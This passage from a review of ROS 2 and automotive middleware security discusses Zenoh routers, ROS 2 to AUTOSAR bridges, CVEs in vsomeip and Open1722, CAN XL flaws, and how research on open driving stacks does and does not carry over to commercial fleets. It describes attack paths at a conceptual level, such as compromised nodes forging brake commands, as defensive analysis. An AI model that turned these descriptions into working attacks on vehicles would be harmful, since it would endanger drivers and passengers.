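An earlier flaw in vsomeip was less serious. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3979* (2024) describes a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The flaw affects versions up to 3.4.10. Its severity score is 4.4, partly because an attacker needs local access.

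### Zenoh

ROS 2 programs that use Zenoh find each other by opening connections, called sessions, to other programs, instead of announcing themselves to the whole network as DDS participants normally do. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROS 2 users commonly run a Zenoh router, a separate program that helps sessions find each other and forwards data between them. One of the paper's four authors works on Zenoh.

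With the standard ROS 2 settings, a program looks for a router on its own computer. To connect two computers, engineers give one router the address of the other. An eavesdropper on the cable would no longer receive regular announcements from every participant, but could still read unencrypted messages on it. An intruder who could reach a router could connect to it and request any topic.

As with the ROS 1 master, if the router fails, new programs can't find the others, but programs that have already connected directly keep exchanging data. Engineers can limit the damage by running a router on each computer. Some DDS systems share this weakness because they also use a central discovery server.

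Zenoh has its own access control. Engineers can require certificates or passwords for connections, encrypt them with TLS, and write rules for who may publish or subscribe. Zenoh names data with expressions structured like folder paths, so a rule can cover one topic or a group of topics. In the example car, one rule could let only the control node publish control commands. These protections are all off by default, as in DDS.

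DDS Security can protect a message all the way from the publisher to the subscriber, whereas TLS protects each connection separately, so a Zenoh router decrypts the messages it forwards and encrypts them again for the next connection. If the example car's control commands passed through a router, malicious code in that router could change them, even though every connection was encrypted. The routers in a Zenoh car would therefore need as much protection as its control node.

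One clear advantage of Zenoh is that its core is written in Rust, a language that normally prevents a program from writing past the end of its reserved memory. This should rule out most errors like the worst Fast DDS flaw of 2026. But a Rust program can still run out of memory or crash when it receives bad data.

Zenoh now has the same level of support in ROS 2 as the main DDS products, but engineers still have to opt in to using it. Few Autoware cars are likely to use it yet, because Autoware 2.0's images contain older ROS 2 releases.

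### Bridges between ROS 2 and AUTOSAR

A company may be able to use both ROS 2 and AUTOSAR. Researchers mostly use ROS 2, while companies developing production vehicles increasingly use AUTOSAR Adaptive, so Iwakami and colleagues built a bridge between them to move research into products faster. They also wanted to let AUTOSAR developers use ROS 2's display and recording tools.

The bridge is a ROS 2 node that also communicates over SOME/IP. To send data to AUTOSAR, it offers a SOME/IP service, subscribes to a ROS topic, converts each message and passes it on. In the other direction, it finds an AUTOSAR service, receives its data and publishes it on a ROS topic. A second program generates the configuration files from a short form, which saves a lot of typing because the file for a point cloud alone is 78 lines long.

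Suppose the example car keeps ROS 2 for driving but uses an AUTOSAR computer to operate the brakes. The bridge subscribes to the control command topic and offers the commands as a service. If DDS Security is off, malicious code in the data logger can publish a false command, and the bridge will convert it and pass it on. The AUTOSAR side may use TLS and check the bridge's certificate, but that proves only that the bridge sent the command, not which ROS node it came from.

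Data also leaks the other way. If a bridge copies AUTOSAR data to a ROS topic so that engineers can watch it on a screen, every node allowed to read that topic can read the data, and by default all nodes are allowed.

Turning on security in both systems would help, but the bridge would then hold valid keys for both. An attacker who took it over could send false data in either direction. The bridge also contains the flaws of both systems. Iwakami and colleagues tested their bridge with Fast DDS and vsomeip 3.4.9, a version affected by both vsomeip flaws. Anyone copying that set-up for a real car would need newer versions.

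Open1722, another COVESA project, carries CAN messages over Ethernet, and two flaws in its receiving program show the risks of connecting a network to a car's CAN bus. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73522 Detail*, the program accepts packets from any sender that uses a particular stream number. This number is fixed in the code and sent unencrypted, so it offers no more protection than a ROS 2 domain number. A packet with more CAN messages than the program has room for can also overwrite the program's memory and may let an attacker run code.

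According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73523 Detail*, when the program rejects a packet, it stores the error code −1 in a variable that can hold only numbers from 0 to 255, so the value becomes 255. The program then uses 255 as the number of messages to forward and sends contents of its own memory onto the CAN bus, the network that connects the car's control units. An attacker on the Ethernet side can therefore put meaningless data on that network without permission to send anything there.

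A safer bridge would carry only the topics the car needs, each in one direction where possible, and reject values outside fixed limits. For the example car, it could carry the control command to the AUTOSAR computer and the vehicle status back, and omit the other five topics.

### Flaws below the middleware

Changing the middleware doesn't protect the last part of a command's route, which in most cars is a CAN bus. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown security flaws in CAN XL, the next version of CAN, which is designed for larger amounts of data. It also reports that CAN XL's core rules for sending messages and handling errors keep every known security weakness of the older versions.

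An attacker must first control a computer on the vehicle's internal network. The flaws could then allow the attacker to intercept and replace messages, take a chosen computer offline, or send conflicting versions of the same message to different computers, such as the brake controller and the driving computer. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar attacks on classic CAN.

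The researchers confirmed all seven flaws in commercial CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test bench that imitated a vehicle network. The flaws are in the standard, so every device that follows it has them. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so there is still time to change the standard. One manufacturer has already released a fix for its device.

CAN XL is a bus protocol, not middleware, so the findings aren't evidence for or against ROS. They matter here because an attack on the bus could make a car lose control of its brakes, whether the car has carefully protected ROS topics or has never run ROS.

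### The case for closed, purpose-built middleware

A carmaker could avoid general-purpose middleware and keep the fixed connections that most current cars use. Engineers record these connections in a communication matrix, which Klüner and colleagues describe as a shared plan of which control unit sends each signal and which units receive it. The engineers also group the units by function, such as the engine or the body, and connect the groups with gateways that allow only limited traffic between them.

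This design has security advantages. It has no discovery process for an intruder to join, and a driving stack with eight programs and seven topics doesn't need to find new participants while the car is moving. A program in one group also can't easily reach another group. The software can be smaller, which leaves fewer places for mistakes and makes certification cheaper.

But fixed connections aren't necessarily authenticated. On a classic CAN bus, a unit under an attacker's control can send a message with another unit's identifier, and the receivers can't detect the forgery. The matrix lists which unit should send each signal, much as the table for the example car lists one intended writer per topic, but a separate mechanism has to enforce those assignments.

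Fixed connections also make a car hard to extend. Klüner and colleagues give the example of a car that drives itself on motorways and parks itself. To drive in a city, its driving computer would need the short-range cameras, which are wired to the parking computer. Engineers might have to add gateways or replace a computer, and the extra data might exceed what the network can carry.

Manufacturers are moving to fewer, more powerful computers that each run several functions, often on Linux or QNX, and are connected by Ethernet. This makes new functions easier to add, but it also puts more programs on each computer and more traffic between different parts of the car. Production cars are becoming more like ROS research cars, and the old separation between functions will protect them less.

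Keeping the code closed is a weaker advantage. It slows attackers down, because studying a program extracted from a car takes longer than reading its source code, but it also discourages researchers who might report a flaw. Iwakami and colleagues cite the expensive licence as one reason little research uses AUTOSAR Adaptive. A short list of published flaws may therefore mean only that few people have looked for them.

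The French security company Quarkslab (2024) audited the Eclipse Kuksa databroker, open vehicle software that gives applications access to data such as a vehicle's speed. It found that subscriptions stayed open after the token that authorised them had expired, so a program could keep receiving data for longer than intended. ROS 2 had a similar problem with outdated permissions. Quarkslab also found that several of the databroker's libraries were out of date, and that a malformed message could cause an error its Python code didn't handle.

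A closed product could easily contain the same mistakes, and its customers might never hear of them. But open code helps only if someone examines it, and Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3.5% of studies on ROS 2 investigate its middleware. A carmaker that buys closed middleware can partly make up for the lack of public scrutiny by paying independent testers to examine the source code and requiring the supplier to fix what they find.

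## How open ROS software shapes security research on self-driving cars

Security researchers mostly attack self-driving software that they can download, so they study Autoware, Apollo and research vehicles running ROS in place of the commercial fleets that carry passengers. Because of this selection effect, published flaws show which software is open to study rather than which is weakest. Some design errors found this way probably exist in closed fleets too, but an attack's success rate on one open stack is weak evidence of how well it would work on another company's cars.

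### Why researchers choose open software

Haque and colleagues say they chose Autoware for LLMSec-AV because it covers every step from sensing to steering, other teams can build exactly the same version, and its public history shows which mistakes the developers later corrected. Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Mobileye and Tesla don't open their code to this kind of analysis. Outsiders get assessment reports, driving statistics and descriptions of safety processes, which are unlikely to reveal whether a robotaxi's data logger can publish a braking command.

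Testing on a real car is also expensive. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of attacks on the AI in self-driving cars, puts the price of a test vehicle at about $250,000. (This is a different team from the one that attacked the robot arm.) Researchers would also need a test track, and they are usually trying to make the car do something dangerous. With Autoware running in a simulator, they can crash the simulated car as many times as they need to.

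Companies that publish their software sometimes help the researchers who attack it. Five of the 13 researchers who wrote *SoK* worked at Baidu Security. Baidu's data security department also supported work on a Hongqi electric car running Apollo for *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026). Such help makes tests more realistic, but it also draws more research towards Apollo.

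### What the surveys count

Shen and colleagues searched the leading conferences from 2017 to 2021 and found 53 papers, containing 54 attacks and nine defences. They sorted the attacks by what the attacker has to do:

| Attack route | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change the surroundings, for example with stickers on a stop sign | 34 | 63.0% |
| Interfere with a sensor, for example by firing a laser at a lidar | 15 | 27.8% |
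| Get inside the car's software or its development | 6 | 11.1% |

One attack counts twice, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

AVGuardian was the only one of the 53 papers that assumed a compromised ROS node, and even there the term "ROS" applies loosely, because its collisions happened in Apollo 5.0, which runs on Cyber RT instead. The assumption is therefore rare in research on the car's AI. It is much more common in research on middleware, which this survey did not set out to cover.

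The survey's overview of attacks doesn't sort them by driving stack, so it doesn't show how many used Autoware or Apollo. No such count seems to exist for the field as a whole. In 36 of the 54 attacks, researchers assume the attacker knows everything about the AI component, including its design and code. That assumption is natural for software anyone can download, but to attack a closed fleet in the same way, an attacker would first have to extract its software.

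Few studies test a whole vehicle. Of the 63 attacks and defences, 16 (25%) included a test of how the complete car would drive. The rest tested only a component, such as the program that finds objects in camera images. Among the whole-car tests, Shen and colleagues list three papers that used a real vehicle and eight that used a simulator. By comparison, every attack in a similar survey of drone security was tested on the complete system.

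The difference matters because a car can recover from a component's mistakes. If perception misses a pedestrian in one image but finds them in the next, the planner may still brake in time. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack can fool the object detector 98% of the time and still fail to mislead the program that tracks objects. They also simulated attacks on stop signs under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the results for the detector often contradicted the results for the car.

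A newer survey, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024), also found few whole-vehicle studies. It started with 9,748 search results, narrowed them to 1,125 by publication venue, and eventually kept 21. Many of the rejected papers were probably irrelevant, so 21 in 9,748 doesn't measure how often researchers test whole vehicles. The survey also can't show how common compromised nodes are, because it defines an attack as something done to the car's surroundings.

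### Attackers who start inside the car

Several of the best-known studies of driving stacks and their middleware begin after the attacker has got in:

| Study | Software | What the attacker can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Apollo 5.0, older Autoware | control one module |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | Apollo 7.0 | alter the lidar's data |
| *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* | Autoware | read and publish lidar topics |
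| Xia and colleagues | ROS 2 systems, including Autoware | control at least one node |
| Haque and colleagues | Autoware | publish messages, call services, change parameters |

None of them measured how hard it would be to reach that position. Haque and colleagues exclude attacks through a supplier, which would be one of the more plausible ways to get a malicious node into a car. DeMarinis and colleagues did measure one kind of entry by searching the internet for open ROS masters, but most of those they found were in research laboratories.

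An attacker inside the car's software can easily produce strong effects. Faking a pedestrian from the roadside requires getting past the camera, the lidar and the tracking software. A compromised node can send the fake pedestrian straight to the planner, and Shen and colleagues point out that such data doesn't have to be physically realistic.

A simple calculation shows what this leaves out. The chance that an attempt ends in a crash is roughly

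*P*(crash) = *P*(entry) × *P*(reaching the ROS network after entry) × *P*(crash once there)

If 1 attempt in 100 takes over the example car's telematics computer, 1 in 10 of those reaches the ROS network, and the attack then works 95% of the time, about 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.95). A paper that tested only the last stage would report a 95% success rate. The first two rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for a robotaxi fleet. They could also change suddenly, because once someone finds a flaw in the telematics software, the same method may work on every car that runs it.

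Starting an attack from inside the system is still a reasonable way to test containment. Engineers need to know what happens if the outer defences fail, and testing only those defences won't show them. Shen and colleagues want more research of this kind because none of the attacks they reviewed targeted planning, and a compromised node is the most direct way to feed the planner bad data. They also want researchers to study the channel that delivers map updates and the one that remote operators use, two possible entry points that none of the papers had examined.

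### A description of ROS that is out of date

Findings about ROS 1 still appear in papers about current vehicles. In their 2024 survey, Curran and colleagues explain, in the present tense, that an attacker can use the address of the ROS master to create a node, hijack an existing one, or record and replay messages. They cite a 2017 paper by Jeong, Choi and colleagues, *A Study on ROS Vulnerabilities and Countermeasure*.

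That source is a two-page paper from a March 2017 conference on human-robot interaction, nine months before the first ROS 2 distribution. Its abstract describes ROS as software for controlling robots and doesn't mention cars. It lists four weaknesses that the team tested: poor authentication, recorded message files, unprotected communication and service hijacking. The two other papers that Curran and colleagues cite for intercepting ROS messages are from 2013 and 2016.

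Their evidence that ROS is popular comes partly from an article about ROS 2, while their evidence that it is easy to attack comes mainly from ROS 1. They later discuss ROS 2, but only its optional security and the problem with old permission files. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that a new ROS 2 car has a master, the central name server used in ROS 1.

The survey's main warning still applies to ROS 2, which also admits unknown programs unless someone turns security on. But the details are outdated. An engineer who followed the survey would look for a master to protect, which ROS 2 doesn't have, and might never think about malformed discovery packets, a more serious problem for a ROS 2 car.

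### Flaws reported in production vehicles

Public records of automotive flaws look quite different from the research on open stacks. Öz (2026) reports in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* that Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 of these flaws. They collected entries from the US National Vulnerability Database for January 2022 to September 2024, checked them against other security sources, and sorted the flaws by affected software, severity and the stage of development at which each mistake arose.

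| Where the flaw was | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| External applications | 36.2% | 150 |
| Chips and embedded software | 23.5% | 97 |
| Telematics | 14.8% | 61 |
| Everything else | 25.5% | 105 |

*Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that about 45% of the vulnerabilities had a high severity rating. The largest group arose while developers were writing code, and the next largest during design.

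Basu and colleagues compared their results with an older study covering 2010 to 2019 and found that the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled. Because a different way of sorting the flaws could have caused the increase by itself, they also sorted the new records using the older study's method, and the share still rose.

Many of the mistakes were ordinary. Basu told gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, that they included passwords nobody had changed since installation. gHale also describes a leak, made public in December 2024, in which a cloud service left data from about 800,000 Volkswagen group electric cars open to the internet for months, including precise locations and owners' contact details. Reading the data required no access to a car's internal network.

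*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) similarly places 321 flaws, 49.5% of its collection, outside the vehicle. Of these, 245 were in cloud platforms. Some phone apps tied remote commands only to the vehicle identification number, which passers-by can usually read through the windscreen.

These records are better evidence of how attackers could get in than the studies of compromised nodes, but they don't count hacked cars. Öz reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Most of the 413 were also missing from the other sources on real attacks that the team checked. A flaw in a phone app may expose a driver's location without giving access to the brakes.

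The records also have a selection effect, because a researcher can test a phone app or a website from a desk, while studying a production car's middleware usually means buying the car and taking its software apart. Some of the shift towards apps and cloud services may therefore reflect what researchers choose to study. The records cover connected cars in general, so they reveal very little about the software inside robotaxis.

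Totals also depend on which flaws a study counts as automotive. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) found 1,663 flaws from 2018 to September 2024, about 246 a year. The newer study's 413 flaws average about 150 a year. The lower rate more likely reflects stricter selection than safer cars.

Basu and colleagues also turned to open projects for source code to examine. They scanned 20 projects that companies use in automotive software or its development and found 827 vulnerable libraries. They acknowledge that these projects may not represent the industry.

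The two kinds of research are easier to combine than to compare, because a flaw in a cloud service or telematics unit could give an attacker the access that middleware studies assume. In 2015 researchers demonstrated a complete attack on a Jeep Cherokee by getting in remotely through the entertainment system and interfering with driving. Fiat Chrysler later recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. A comparable test on a ROS-based car would have to reach the brakes through the operator's cloud service.

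### The case for open test systems

Researchers have a good argument for using Autoware and Apollo, because another team can download the same version, repeat the attack and test whether a fix works. If a robotaxi company announced that its cars had resisted an attack, outsiders could not check the claim, and nobody could compare its cars with a competitor's.

Even with an open driving stack, security research is harder to repeat when the code for the attack is unavailable. Shen and colleagues could find code for only 7 of 34 papers from security conferences, and for 1 of 12 that attacked sensors. At computer vision and machine learning conferences, more than half the papers came with code.

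They also defend simulation, having found that results for several representative attacks in a good simulator closely matched those in the physical world. Curran and colleagues are more sceptical and describe a substantial gap between simulated and real vehicles. Both can be right, since a simulator may accurately reproduce a sticker on a stop sign but not the behaviour of a busy processor. Processor behaviour matters more for attacks on middleware, because delays depend on the car's actual computers and network.

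The strongest argument for applying these findings to closed stacks is that design errors recur. Hong and colleagues found excess permissions in both Apollo and Autoware, which have different developers and ran on different middleware. It would be surprising if every closed stack had avoided such errors.

### Which findings carry over

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published academic attacks on sign recognition against cars on sale in the United States. The attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% on academic models, but only 2 of the 30 combinations tested on commercial cars worked, or 6.7%. Both successes were against the same function, where the attacks could work every time. Even for that function, only a third of the combinations worked, so the academic average was higher than the result for any system tested.

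Those systems read signs and have nothing to do with ROS, but the result is a reason to distrust any success rate that someone has moved from one product to another. Findings about design should travel better:

| Finding | Where researchers found it | Where it probably applies |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can join without proving who they are | ROS 1, ROS 2 and other middleware with default settings | any car whose engineers kept such defaults |
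| Modules have rights they don't need | Apollo 5.0, older Autoware | most stacks with large, shared message formats |
| The planner trusts a false list of objects | modular driving stacks | any stack with such a list and no independent check |
| An intruder can misuse the master | ROS 1 | ROS 1 only |
| A malformed packet crashes the program | certain versions of Fast DDS | any product that contains those versions, with or without ROS |
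| One node can publish every kind of position on /tf | Autoware | ROS software that shares the topic in this way |

Missing authentication in open ROS software is a reason to check whether a company's fleet has the same flaw, but the company may have turned on DDS Security or built its own protection. Overprivilege is harder to rule out because it can remain even when authentication works perfectly, though the 581 surplus rights that Hong and colleagues counted apply only to Apollo 5.0.

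Some of these findings may apply less to cars in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into steering, because those cars have no separate list of objects for an attacker to falsify. False sensor data would remain a danger, since camera images and point clouds still have to reach the neural network.

To allow for such differences, Haque and colleagues kept their 18 classes of weakness separate from the ROS 2 examples of each. In principle, someone could adapt the list to Apollo by rewriting only the examples, but the researchers have tested the list on just one stack.

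A robotaxi company could check its software for overprivilege without publishing any code. The method that Hong and colleagues used needs the source code, which the company already has. The company could then release the number of surplus rights alongside its crash statistics.
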